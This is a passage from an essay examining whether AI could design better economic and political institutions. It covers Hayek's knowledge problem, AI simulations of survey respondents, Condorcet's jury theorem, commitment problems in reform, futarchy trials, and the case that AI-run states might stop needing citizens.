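Designers can require simple rules from the start, but this limits what the rules can do. Thach and colleagues restricted their model to rules that score projects and fund them in order, so the result fits on one line. DeepMind's AI designer had no memory of earlier rounds, so people can draw its rule as a simple chart, but it couldn't punish repeat free-riders as the human referees could.

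A complicated rule may be easier to accept if its results are easy to check. The rule GPT-6 Astra found needs a computer, but it can produce a table of payments along with the committee. Anyone with the ballots and the table could confirm by addition that no group has a fair complaint, without knowing how the computer chose the committee.

People can also simplify a design after AI has found it. In 2025 much of the DeepMind team published a second experiment, in which an AI system shared out a common resource that depended on players giving something back. It learned to be more generous when there was plenty and to give less for a while to people who kept everything. The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to the players, which proved more popular.

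## Knowledge that reasoning alone cannot supply

DeepMind's designer learned how people respond to inequality because researchers could watch many of them play a ten-round game. According to premise 3 of the sceptical case, nobody can collect such facts about a whole economy or country, however well they reason.

### Hayek's two claims

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) answered socialists who thought a planning board could run an economy. He argued that the facts the board would need are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come on the market. The board can't get this knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

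Prices solve part of the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that people find out through competition which things are worth making and how scarce they are, whereas economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods. He also argued that people could not report all their skills to a government agency, because much of what they know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they can use only once they learn from prices where to look.

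Suppose a planner runs a town's cafés. One manager knows that the office next door empties on Fridays, and could tell the planner. But nobody knows whether nurses coming off the night shift would pay £6 for a hot breakfast at five in the morning. Even the nurses can only guess, because they have never had to choose between the breakfast and the £6.

The planner can deal with the Friday problem by collecting more information, which computers make easy. The breakfast problem is harder because the information doesn't exist yet. The planner would have to open a café at that hour, charge real money and close it if it failed. A planner who did this for every product would have rebuilt much of a market.

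Hayek conceded that a market produces less than people could make if one computer had everything anyone knew or could learn. But like Demsetz, he objected to judging markets by an unattainable ideal. He also argued that nobody can test the merits of competition in the cases that matter, because measuring how much it discovers would require knowing in advance what there was to discover. He relied instead on comparisons between societies, which are good evidence against Soviet planning but can't show how much today's markets leave undiscovered.

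### Gathering knowledge and combining it

Goldstein and Salib distinguish between gathering knowledge from people and combining it. They accept that computers have made it much easier to combine knowledge without markets. But they doubt that AI could replace markets for gathering it, because people reveal what they want by choosing among real products at real prices, and sometimes have no settled preference until they choose.

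A planner looks much better when someone else has already gathered the information it needs. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated a planner and two kinds of market in 15 invented economies. The planner did best in all of them, with an average welfare loss of about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market. But the planner started with a table of what each industry needs from the others, which the market's firms never used. About 41 percent of the industries in a typical economy had no firm, and there were no new products to discover. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that these choices favour the planner and that the result doesn't show planning works better in reality.

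Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more serious case against Hayek in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere, and lets a head office process far more of it. Companies began to do this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

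Their model compares a chain whose head office owns all *N* outlets with one whose managers own their own. Head office can process information about only *K* outlets. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the outlets, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise alone. With 21 cafés and α at 0.5, λ has to exceed 4.65 if head office can keep track of seven cafés, but only 1.55 if AI lets it keep track of all 21.

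Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that depend on rare events or unusual tastes, but think such decisions will shrink as a share of the economy. Rare events may remain hard for models to handle. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that developers train models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in unusual situations, and that a model may give no sign that it has encountered one.

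AI could also give local owners knowledge that is now held at head office. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies that head office holds much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply. A restaurant owner with a good AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

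That doubt seems right to me. Walmart learns what its customers want partly because they can shop elsewhere, and it buys at prices that other companies helped set. Its success weakens Hayek's 1945 claim as it applies within a company, but doesn't show how a planner with no rivals would discover what to sell.

### Interviewing people and imitating them

AI might also gather some of this knowledge. It could interview everyone, infer people's preferences from their behavior, or simulate people and see how they respond.

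*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious test of interviewing. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The team gave each person's transcript and survey answers to a model, in the latest version Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched 72.8 percent of theirs. People matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, and a model given only their demographic details matched 60.4 percent. Each participant received $60, so paying a million people would cost $60 million, which a government could afford.

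The results were much worse when participants played games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.29 on average, no better than the 0.28 from guessing the group's average for everybody. The participants' own repeated choices differed by only 0.21, so they weren't entirely random, but the interviews hadn't captured what drove them. This is close to Hayek's second claim, although a model trained on more behaviour might still learn to predict such choices.

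Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also ran a harder test of opinions. They gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulated "twins". Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only 0.20. The twins were no more accurate than models given only 14 demographic facts. They estimated the average answer about as well as a poll of ten people would.

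*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that low average error can hide this weakness, because a model that guesses near the average for everyone is rarely far off. Such a model may be good enough to forecast a national opinion poll, but it can't replace a market, which has to find the few people who want something unusual.

Records of real behaviour avoid the gap between what people say and what they do. But they cover only options already offered, at prices already charged, and designers of institutions usually want to know about something new. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published statistics from about 40 countries. On familiar kinds of opinion survey, the model correctly predicted whether a group would be above or below its national average 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simple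 statistical model.

Imam, whose company sells the model, then used it to predict how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure. A standard transport formula predicted that 9.3 percent would change their behaviour. The model predicted 11.8 percent when it started from that formula, but 45 percent without it. Without the formula, it also hardly distinguished between short and long delays. Nobody can check the forecast until the closure happens, but the model clearly needed the formula to get a plausible answer.

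### Simulated markets

Even if imitating individuals is hard, AI agents might discover something by trading with one another. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues that together determined whether an asset would pay 1 or nothing. A trader who sees the price rise can infer that another trader has a favourable clue, so the price should move towards the asset's true value.

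In the two easier versions, the typical market's final probability for the right answer was close to 1. It was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. The hardest version required traders to work out what others had inferred from one another's trades, which people also find difficult. In April 2026, stronger models did better on every version except the hardest, where they were confidently wrong less often but weren't right more often.

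Later models may well solve that version too, since it is a reasoning problem. Hayek's second claim would still hold, because Galanis supplied all the clues. A simulated market can combine the information its traders already have, but its traders cannot find out how real nurses would respond to a breakfast that nobody has sold.

### Voters as a source of knowledge

The same distinction helps in assessing an old argument for democracy, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options when one is better for everybody. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

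Suppose 101 voters are each right 55 percent of the time. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

∑ from *k* = 51 to 101 of C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.84,

where C(101, *k*) counts the ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. With 1,001 voters, the chance is 99.9 percent.

A majority is much less accurate when voters share mistakes. Suppose ten of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, which is right 55 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy falls from 84 to about 75 percent. If 30 voters copy it, accuracy falls to 55 percent, the same as the newspaper's, because the other 71 would have to split at least 51 to 20 against the newspaper to overrule it. Real voters share news sources, parties and friends, so a country with millions of voters may have far fewer independent opinions.

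An accurate AI adviser would weaken the argument in another way. Suppose the adviser is right 90 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the voters. The best way to combine them is to give the adviser

ln(0.9/0.1) / ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 11 votes.

Together, the adviser and the 101 voters are right about 93 percent of the time, three points more than the adviser alone. If the adviser is right 99 percent of the time, the voters add about a twentieth of a point. If they all consult the adviser before voting, they add nothing, because the vote just counts one opinion 101 times.

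Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument for democracy may become less compelling as individual predictions improve. But the theorem covers only questions with a right answer for everyone, such as which of two flood barriers would protect a town better, and not questions such as who should pay for the barrier. When people vote on who should pay, the government also learns from their votes what they want, and an adviser would have to learn this from the voters somehow.

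### Removing bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy in a way that requires much less of voters. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that the important question is how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule. To do this, voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy would be best.

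A simple case shows how well this can work. Suppose voters choose new governments blindly, and half of those they choose are good. Each term has a two-in-three chance of success under a good government and a one-in-three chance under a bad one. Voters keep a government after a success and dismiss it after a failure. Good governments then last three terms on average and bad ones one and a half, so the country has a good government two thirds of the time. If voters could never dismiss a government, the country would have an even chance of being stuck with a bad one.

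The method works less well when results arrive late. A government that neglects its dams may look successful for ten years, and the flood may come under its successor. Voters also blame governments for droughts and foreign recessions. An AI adviser could improve elections, rather than replace them, by warning voters about the dams and estimating how much of a recession was the government's fault.

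Popper's argument also applies to anything an AI system designs. If a designer can't know in advance how a constitution will work, the country needs a way to abandon it. Goldstein and Salib note that democracies already have procedures for changing their rules, including those for elections. A design that looked better in theory but was harder to reverse could easily be the worse choice.

### Why institutions need trials

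People adapt to new rules, so their behaviour under the old ones can mislead a designer. In 1993, New Zealand held its last election under plurality voting, and the two largest parties won 70 percent of the vote. Anyone using those ballots to test the proportional system that replaced it would have assumed the same share again. In 1996, under the new system, the two parties won 62 percent. Other things had changed in three years, but supporters of small parties also had less reason to fear wasting their votes. The country didn't hold a referendum on keeping the system until 2011, when 58 percent voted in favour.

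Nobody can rerun New Zealand's history under the old system to see what would have happened. Comparing many countries is of limited help because there are too few of them. Suppose a new constitution would raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year, enough to make a country 28 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been. Suppose also that countries' average annual growth over a decade varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A standard randomised trial would need about 280 countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, and there are fewer than 200. A superhuman statistician could use other evidence, such as the effects on particular industries or towns, but would still have too few countries for such a trial.

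Smaller institutions are easier to test because there are more of them. Italy has thousands of towns, which is why economists could measure how runoff elections affect local taxes. There are far fewer central banks and supreme courts to compare.

A better designer might need fewer trials, however. In his 2023 Understanding AI essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses Hayek to argue that superhuman planners would still need trial and error. He cites Thomas Edison, who tested 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Lee put the objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who replied that a smarter designer could pick, from a huge range of designs, one that would work despite uncertainty about the details.

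Bostrom was talking about molecular machines, but the reply applies to institutions too. A designer who can't tell whether voters will be honest can look for a rule that works tolerably either way. Such a rule usually gives up some performance, though, and it protects only against responses the designer has thought of. It is hard to think of them all, as shown by the investors who bought up television stations before the US spectrum auction.

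### Using simulation to choose what to try

Simulation is more useful for choosing which designs to try than for replacing trials. DeepMind's team used its virtual players to choose rules, then tested those rules on real people.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 designs, of which ten are good, and a simulation passes 80 percent of the good designs and 10 percent of the bad ones. It would pass 107 designs, eight of them good. Designers would then have to try about 13 designs for each good one they found, instead of about 100. This requires a fairly reliable simulation, and results from the models that Park and colleagues tested are only partly encouraging. The models overstated the effects in five experiments by a factor of about five, but mostly ranked those effects correctly. Ranking matters more for screening, although five experiments are too few to rely on.

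A city that assigns children to schools could try 13 designs, perhaps several at once in different districts. A country that holds elections every four years would need more than 150 years to try 13 constitutions for three elections each. Countries could divide the trials among themselves, but some would have to agree to go first.

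## Improvements that are known but not adopted

A country has good reason not to be the first to try a new constitution, but many places also have not adopted designs that have worked elsewhere for decades. Premise 4 of the sceptical case is that interests and distrust block such improvements. If so, a better reasoner would mostly produce good plans that nobody carries out.

### Water for a poor city

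In October 2025, Fukuyama responded to an engineer at a leading AI company who had suggested that AI would soon provide clean water to cities that lack it. The obstacles he mentions include residents who don't want higher bills, business owners who don't want the streets torn up for new pipes, unionised workers, a finance minister who has other priorities and can't raise taxes, and armed gangs that buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

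Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it would improve the result. A baker with flour for 100 loaves and yeast for 20 gains nothing from more flour, because only the yeast is binding. Fukuyama claims that a shortage of intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth. If he is right, a cleverer engineer would help the city about as little as more flour would help the baker. A weaker claim is that the city lacks other things as well as intelligence, so more intelligence would help but wouldn't be enough.

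The water example supports the weaker claim much better. Some of the objections are about money, and better engineering can reduce the cost. If a cheaper way of laying pipes cut the price of the system from £100 million to £60 million, bills and taxes would rise less. Fukuyama also writes that people lack a plan for putting a good system in place in a particular city, and working one out is partly a reasoning problem. But a plan would not disarm the gangs by itself.

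Some cities have overcome these obstacles. Phnom Penh's water authority lost 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft in 1993, but only about 6 percent by 2008. Its director during this period, Ek Sonn Chan, made even powerful customers pay their bills. He also had foreign aid and the prime minister's backing, which a better engineer could not have supplied.

### Why deals that help everyone fail

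If a reform does more good than harm, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The Coase theorem generalises this idea, saying that people will agree on an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start, if bargaining costs nothing and agreements are enforceable. In a 2003 paper, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Daron Acemoglu argued that politics doesn't work this way because nobody can force the people who control a government to keep their promises, as a court can with two companies that sign a contract. Political bargains therefore have the same commitment problem as kidney exchanges.

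Suppose an automated water system would save a city's residents £30 million a year after paying for itself, and would cost 1,000 water workers £10,000 a year each in lost wages, or £10 million in total. The council promises the workers £12 million a year in compensation. Compared with today, the yearly results are:

| | Residents | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Reform, promise kept | +£18 million | +£2 million |
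| Reform, promise broken | +£30 million | −£10 million |
| No reform | 0 | 0 |

Everyone gains if the council keeps its promise. But the workers can resist only while they run the old system, because a strike would shut off the water. Once machines have replaced them, a new council can win votes by ending the payments and cutting bills. If the workers think the council will keep its promise with probability *p*, they expect to gain only if

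12*p* > 10, or *p* > 5/6.

Workers who think the chance of payment is two in three will strike, and the city will lose a reform worth £20 million a year. Raising the promise to £25 million a year may not help. The workers would then need only a 40 percent chance of payment, but a future council would have twice as much to gain by stopping the payments.

The city could pay the workers before they lose their jobs. Ten years of lost wages come to £100 million, so it would probably have to borrow, and lenders would also wonder whether a future council would repay them. Governments with good credit can pay in advance, and so can reformers who already have buyers. In the American spectrum auction, the government paid television stations for their channels with money from mobile companies.

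Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used the same problem to explain why elites sometimes give up power. In their model, a rich elite rules, and the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as during an economic crisis. The elite would like to prevent a revolution by promising to redistribute wealth later, but the poor know the elite could break that promise once the crisis passes and they can no longer revolt. The elite may then have to extend the vote, because that gives the poor lasting power to redistribute wealth themselves. If democracy would cost the elite too much, the elite may choose repression instead, even though both sides would be better off if the promise could be trusted.

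The model also explains why rulers may block economic growth. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rulers of the Habsburg and Russian empires resisted railways and factories in the early nineteenth century because they feared losing power. Subjects who grew rich from industry could have promised to leave their emperor on the throne, but he would have had no way to hold them to it.

History alone can't show that commitment was the obstacle in such cases, since rulers may also have misjudged what railways would do. *The Political Coase Theorem* tested the role of commitment in a laboratory by varying how far players could bind themselves. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit, even when using them required redistributing political power.

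### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Hanson's futarchy is a useful case for premise 4 because its inventor has promoted it for 25 years and no country has adopted it. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) called the space of possible governments vast and largely unexplored. His proposal assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that betting markets are the best general way to gather it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well.

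People would bet on how each proposed law would affect a measure of national welfare chosen by their representatives. Suppose a contract pays £1 for every point that the measure reaches in ten years. In one market, trades count only if parliament adopts a new road tax, and the contract's price is £103. In a second market, trades count only if parliament doesn't adopt the tax, and the price is £101. Traders therefore expect two more points of welfare with the tax, so it becomes law. The organisers then cancel the trades in the second market and return the money.

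Hanson's diagnosis is nearly the opposite of Fukuyama's. He grants that commitment problems contribute to bad policy, but doubts that countries would adopt bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad. People in Fukuyama's city already know their policy is bad. Futarchy might still get the water system approved, because it takes the decision away from the officials whom opponents can pressure, but those opponents would have to accept futarchy first.

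The evidence that betting markets forecast well is fairly good. According to Hanson, they were closer to the results of American presidential elections than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. At the computer company Hewlett-Packard, they beat the official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. But those markets only predicted events, while under futarchy the prices would determine what happens, which causes new problems.

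One problem, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, is that market prices can reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose a city's welfare will be 110 if the economy does well and 90 if it does badly, and a new stadium would lower it by 2 either way. If the mayor is expected to approve the stadium only in good times, contracts that depend on approval are worth 108 and those that depend on rejection are worth 90. Traders who price both contracts correctly will make the stadium look 18 points better than no stadium, although building it would lower welfare.

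Letting the market decide instead of the mayor may not remove the bias, because prices move with economic news, so approval can still be a sign that the economy is doing well. A more reliable solution is to pick a random share of cases, decide those by chance, and settle bets only on them, but few voters would want chance to decide whether their city builds a stadium.

Another problem is that people can profit from getting bad proposals approved. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm found that a fully informed trader with no other stake can sometimes gain by causing a worse option to win. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains several attacks on online organisations that approve whatever raises the price of their own tokens, which are similar to shares.

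For example, a consultant asks such an organisation for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Traders think each token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails, and the rules approve the proposal only if the "pass" price is 2 percent higher than the "fail" price. The consultant therefore offers $1.02 for every token on the "pass" side, and loses 4 cents on each one bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000 but collects $1 million. The consultant loses money overall only if they sell more than 25 million.

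Futarchy also has a commitment problem. Suppose a supplier asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to harm the organisation if it refuses. Because of the threat, the market correctly prices the organisation's token at $0.965 after a refusal and $0.99 after a payment, so the payment is approved. An organisation known never to pay would probably not be threatened. Futarchy compares the options in each case separately, so it can't adopt such a policy, and a city that used it might end up paying its water gangs.

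One reader replied that traders would see a first payment as a sign of more to come. If a harmful proposal took only 1 or 2 percent, they might still value the token 5 to 10 percent lower if it passed, so the market would reject it. That could deter some attacks, but only if passing one proposal makes later ones more likely to pass. The essay concludes that trusted reviewers have to screen proposals. Both this screening and the choice of what to measure bring back some of the politics that Hanson wanted to avoid. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a handful of people might settle the question and the values built into it, even if the members approve their choice in a routine vote.

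### Results from trials

Some of the best data come from Optimism, an online organisation that oversees a group of blockchain networks. In 2025 it had a betting market and its usual grants committee each choose five projects from the same 22. The aim was to increase the money people deposited on its networks over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part in the market, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that the organisers removed.

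The market and the committee agreed on two projects. The market's choices attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the committee's, but most of the difference came from one project. The committee had ranked that project sixth, one point short of fifth place. The market also picked the worst performer. Its forecasts for its five projects totaled about $239 million in growth, roughly $200 million too high. Traders used play money, so they lost no real money by being too optimistic.

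A committee member complained that the committee had only a list of names and no details of how the projects would spend the money, which made it a poor comparison. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that growth seemed to reflect trends that began before the grants. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether futarchy makes better decisions, though it suggests that futarchy isn't obviously worse than a committee with little information.

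MetaDAO, an organisation that uses futarchy for its own decisions and runs it for others, offers a longer trial. It hired Hanson as an adviser in 2025, according to CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025). At least a dozen teams have used its markets, as Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports, but some well-known ones also keep ordinary voting. MetaDAO's founder admitted underestimating how hard it is for people to learn the system. Any three members of a group of six can still remove or cancel proposals, according to Blockworks. A token's market price also reveals little about decisions too small to affect it.

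*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) found that futarchy would have agreed with past decisions at an organisation that funds medical research. But the researchers estimated the results of each option themselves rather than running markets, and they already knew how the votes had gone.

Companies have tried simpler betting markets, which forecast things like whether a project will meet its deadline but don't make decisions. Hanson said in an interview that there had been about 100 trials, and that the markets were usually at least as accurate as the company's existing methods. Most companies still stopped using them. Hanson thinks this is because managers form alliances around projects and don't want a market price that could embarrass them or change a week later. This is his interpretation, and some markets also closed because too few employees took part. But if he is right, managers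 protecting their own interests can block a cheap improvement even in companies that face competition.

The law is another obstacle. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses a recent Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson writes that it has been hard to find organisations willing to run the trials needed to work out the details. We therefore don't know that futarchy is an improvement, as we do with a good water system, and politics may have blocked the experiments that would show whether it works.

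### Advisers that leaders trust

Shulman is more hopeful about overcoming politics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that trusted AI advisers would make bad policies harder to sustain, and his main example is COVID-19. The pandemic cost more than $10 trillion. If a disaster that large has a 1 percent chance each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and Shulman thinks spending about that much on prevention would have been worthwhile.

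Much of Shulman's argument is about blame. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. If national leaders had trusted an AI adviser, an official who followed its advice could have reported the truth and pointed to the advice if things went badly. Shulman thinks American politicians spent far too little on producing vaccines early because they risked embarrassment if a vaccine they paid for failed. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 to $100 for every dollar they saved. If voters could see that a trusted system recommended buying the vaccines, they would blame a politician who refused.

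AI advice could work without persuading everyone. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and an adviser could have shown him which delays in the trials were preventing that. Shulman also thinks the political effect would be enormous if even 5 percent of voters switched to the party that an honest AI system expected to leave them better off.

Such advice helps most when leaders are mistaken about their own interests, or when voters blame the wrong people. It helps much less when everyone already understands the situation. The water workers, for example, know that a future council might break its promise, and an accurate forecast could make them more certain that it would.

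People also have to believe the advice. Shulman points out that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, has reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. Leaders could use systems that their own allies had built or inspected. The public might be more convinced if systems built by rival parties gave the same forecast. A conservative who distrusted the government's vaccine advice might accept the same advice from an AI system built by conservatives.

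But people often prefer news that flatters their side, and may choose AI systems the same way. Shulman expects few people to buy a service that openly promises to lie to them. He worries more about a service that treats a religious or political belief as beyond question and reasons honestly about everything else. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, though he thinks it could also make things much worse.

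### Finding a deal

AI could also help people reach the bargains that politics now misses. Shulman expects it to make businesses and countries better at working out agreements. In the water city, a good negotiator might replace the single large promise with a series of payments. The city could automate a tenth of the system each year and give each group of 100 workers ten years' wages, £10 million in total, before their jobs end.

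If every completed stage saves £3 million a year and the city uses all the savings to repay its debt, the debt peaks at £22 million in the fourth year, ignoring interest. The city pays it off in the eighth year and avoids borrowing £100 million at the start. Residents have to wait for lower bills, but the workers no longer depend on a promise. A human negotiator could have found this plan too, but AI would make such a negotiator affordable for every city and could look for plans in far more complicated cases.

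An AI system could also talk to far more people. Suppose the roadworks would cost 500 shopkeepers between £0 and £10,000 each, and £5,000 on average. The system could interview all of them cheaply, but they have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and the limits on trade with private information apply to them too. Paying everyone the maximum would cost £5 million to cover losses of £2.5 million. Checking sales records would reduce the overpayment, but it can't reveal everything a shopkeeper stands to lose.

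Shulman suggests that AI systems may be easier to inspect than people, so rivals could verify how a system will behave. A council and a union might both examine a system and then let it control the compensation fund. That could make the promise of compensation more credible, but the system would then have not only good judgement but also power over money, and a future council might still vote to take the fund back.

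### When opponents have the same tools

The union, the gangs and the finance minister would have AI advisers too. Shulman expects cheap AI labour to produce thorough and convincing propaganda for positions that now have few skilled defenders. Opponents could also use it to find legal grounds for delay. Opponents have an advantage if a reform needs everyone's agreement. If four groups can each veto the water system, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting it, the chance that all four accept is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. That rises to 66 percent if better bargaining raises each group's chance to 90 percent, and falls to 13 percent if better resistance lowers each group's chance to 60 percent.

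Reformers may gain more, however, because small, well-organised lobbies already employ lawyers and economists. A taxpayer who loses £6 a year to a farm subsidy won't spend an evening studying the law, but a nearly free AI assistant could do so and point out which local politicians support the subsidy. If this kind of help spread widely, it could weaken the advantage that small groups have in politics. But taxpayers would have to act on what they learn, and £6 a year is still not much of a reason to change one's vote.

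### What premise 4 does to premise 2

Evidence for premise 4 counts against premise 2, because a city that knows of a better water system but can't adopt it doesn't have a nearly optimal one. Sceptics can still say that the flaw isn't remediable, but better advice and bargaining might change that by making it easier to switch.

Interests and distrust may also block a design only temporarily. Hanson recalls that Britain basically banned the formation of joint-stock companies in 1720, after a speculative bubble. Parliament didn't repeal the law until 1825, so for about a century people knew about an early form of the corporation but mostly could not use it.

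## Whether democracy stays the best design once AI takes part

The arguments so far rest mostly on the assumption that people do the voting, governing and fighting. Premise 5 of the sceptical case is that the designs that suit such a world will remain the best when AI systems do much of this work. Democracy is a hard test of this premise because it depends on facts about people, such as how long it takes to raise a voter and how many soldiers a ruler needs.

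### What Goldstein and Salib defend

In their August 2026 paper, Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for democracy one at a time, identify the conditions each one needs, and ask whether those conditions would survive very capable AI, explosive economic growth and the settlement of space. Their verdicts vary:

| Argument for democracy | What might change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many voters together know more than one | Individual forecasts become very accurate, so extra opinions add less | Weaker |
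| Leaders who need many supporters provide things that benefit everyone | Nothing obvious | About the same |
| Elections make promises to the poor credible | Surveillance makes revolt harder, but cheap weapons make it easier | Unclear, possibly stronger |
| Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed | Policy becomes harder to get right in advance, and dictators might live much longer | Stronger |
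| People with different values can compromise | AI systems and enhanced humans bring new kinds of disagreement | Stronger |

They claim that no undemocratic system would do better on average than democracy, by which they mean elections together with limits on power, such as separate branches of government and individual rights. This definition is broad enough to include one future they imagine, a civilisation of countless planets that share a few basic rules and otherwise govern themselves in their own ways. A country could also replace plurality voting with a Condorcet method, or let citizens delegate their votes freely, and still be a democracy in this sense. So even if they are right, there could be a lot of room for improvement within democracy.

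They compare people who expect AI to bring disaster with Karl Marx, who saw real trends in early industry, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of capital, and predicted a crisis. But democracies responded with redistribution and the welfare state, in ways that nobody could have planned. How far this precedent applies to AI depends on why democracies responded. Workers in 1900 could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers. If those pressures mattered as much as votes did, the welfare state is weaker evidence that democracies would respond similarly in a world where machines can replace both workers and soldiers.

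### How many supporters a ruler needs

The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy, the coalition is roughly half the voters. An autocrat may need only a few generals and officials from a large population.

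Suppose a country has 1,000 residents and a budget of 1,000. The ruler can divide the money among supporters or spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 5 to every resident. A ruler who needs ten supporters can pay them 100 each, which they prefer to clean water. A ruler who needs 500 could pay them only 2 each, so clean water is the better way to keep their support. The two options are equally good at 200 supporters, who would each get 5 in cash. Clean water is worth 5,000 to the country, five times what it costs, but the ruler with ten supporters has no reason to provide it.

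The size of the selectorate matters too. If the ruler can pick ten supporters from all 1,000 residents, each supporter is easy to replace. A supporter who helped a rival take over would have a 1 percent chance of being among the ten the rival then needed. Even if the rival paid those ten 100 each, the supporter could expect only 1 from switching sides, so the ruler can buy loyalty for slightly more than that and keep nearly all the budget. A king who needs ten of only twenty nobles has to pay much more, because each noble would have an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition.

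Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why these incentives should weaken in the far future. However, the theory takes the number of supporters a ruler needs as given, and AI might change that number. On a podcast about their paper, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need a human coalition. In the example, a president who has to win 500 votes provides clean water. If AI soldiers would keep that president in office after a lost election, only the people who control the soldiers matter as supporters, even though the election law hasn't changed. If there are ten of them, they get 100 each and the president stops providing clean water.

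### States that no longer need their citizens' work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes a broader version of this argument. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, so they have a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did nearly all the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and would have little incentive to give citizens a say. This could happen without a coup or a rebellion by machines. People might still receive an income, but the economy and the state would respond less and less to what they wanted.

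Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution to avoid starving, so parties would compete to offer it. And if taxes on AI gave ordinary people a large share of the country's income, they would remain the main customers, and companies would still have to make what those people wanted.

They also think the disempowerment argument misuses research on oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi argued that governments which live on oil money can neglect their citizens, but his theory covers only income from abroad that a few people can collect. A government that taxed its citizens' AI systems would still rely on those citizens to pay. If citizens refused, or shut the machines down, the government would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike today.

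How much this protects people depends on who owns the AI systems. Suppose 1,000 citizens own equal shares of all the AI systems in a country. If 600 of them refuse to pay, the government loses 60 percent of its AI revenue. But if ten people own all the systems, the government loses nothing when the other 990 refuse.

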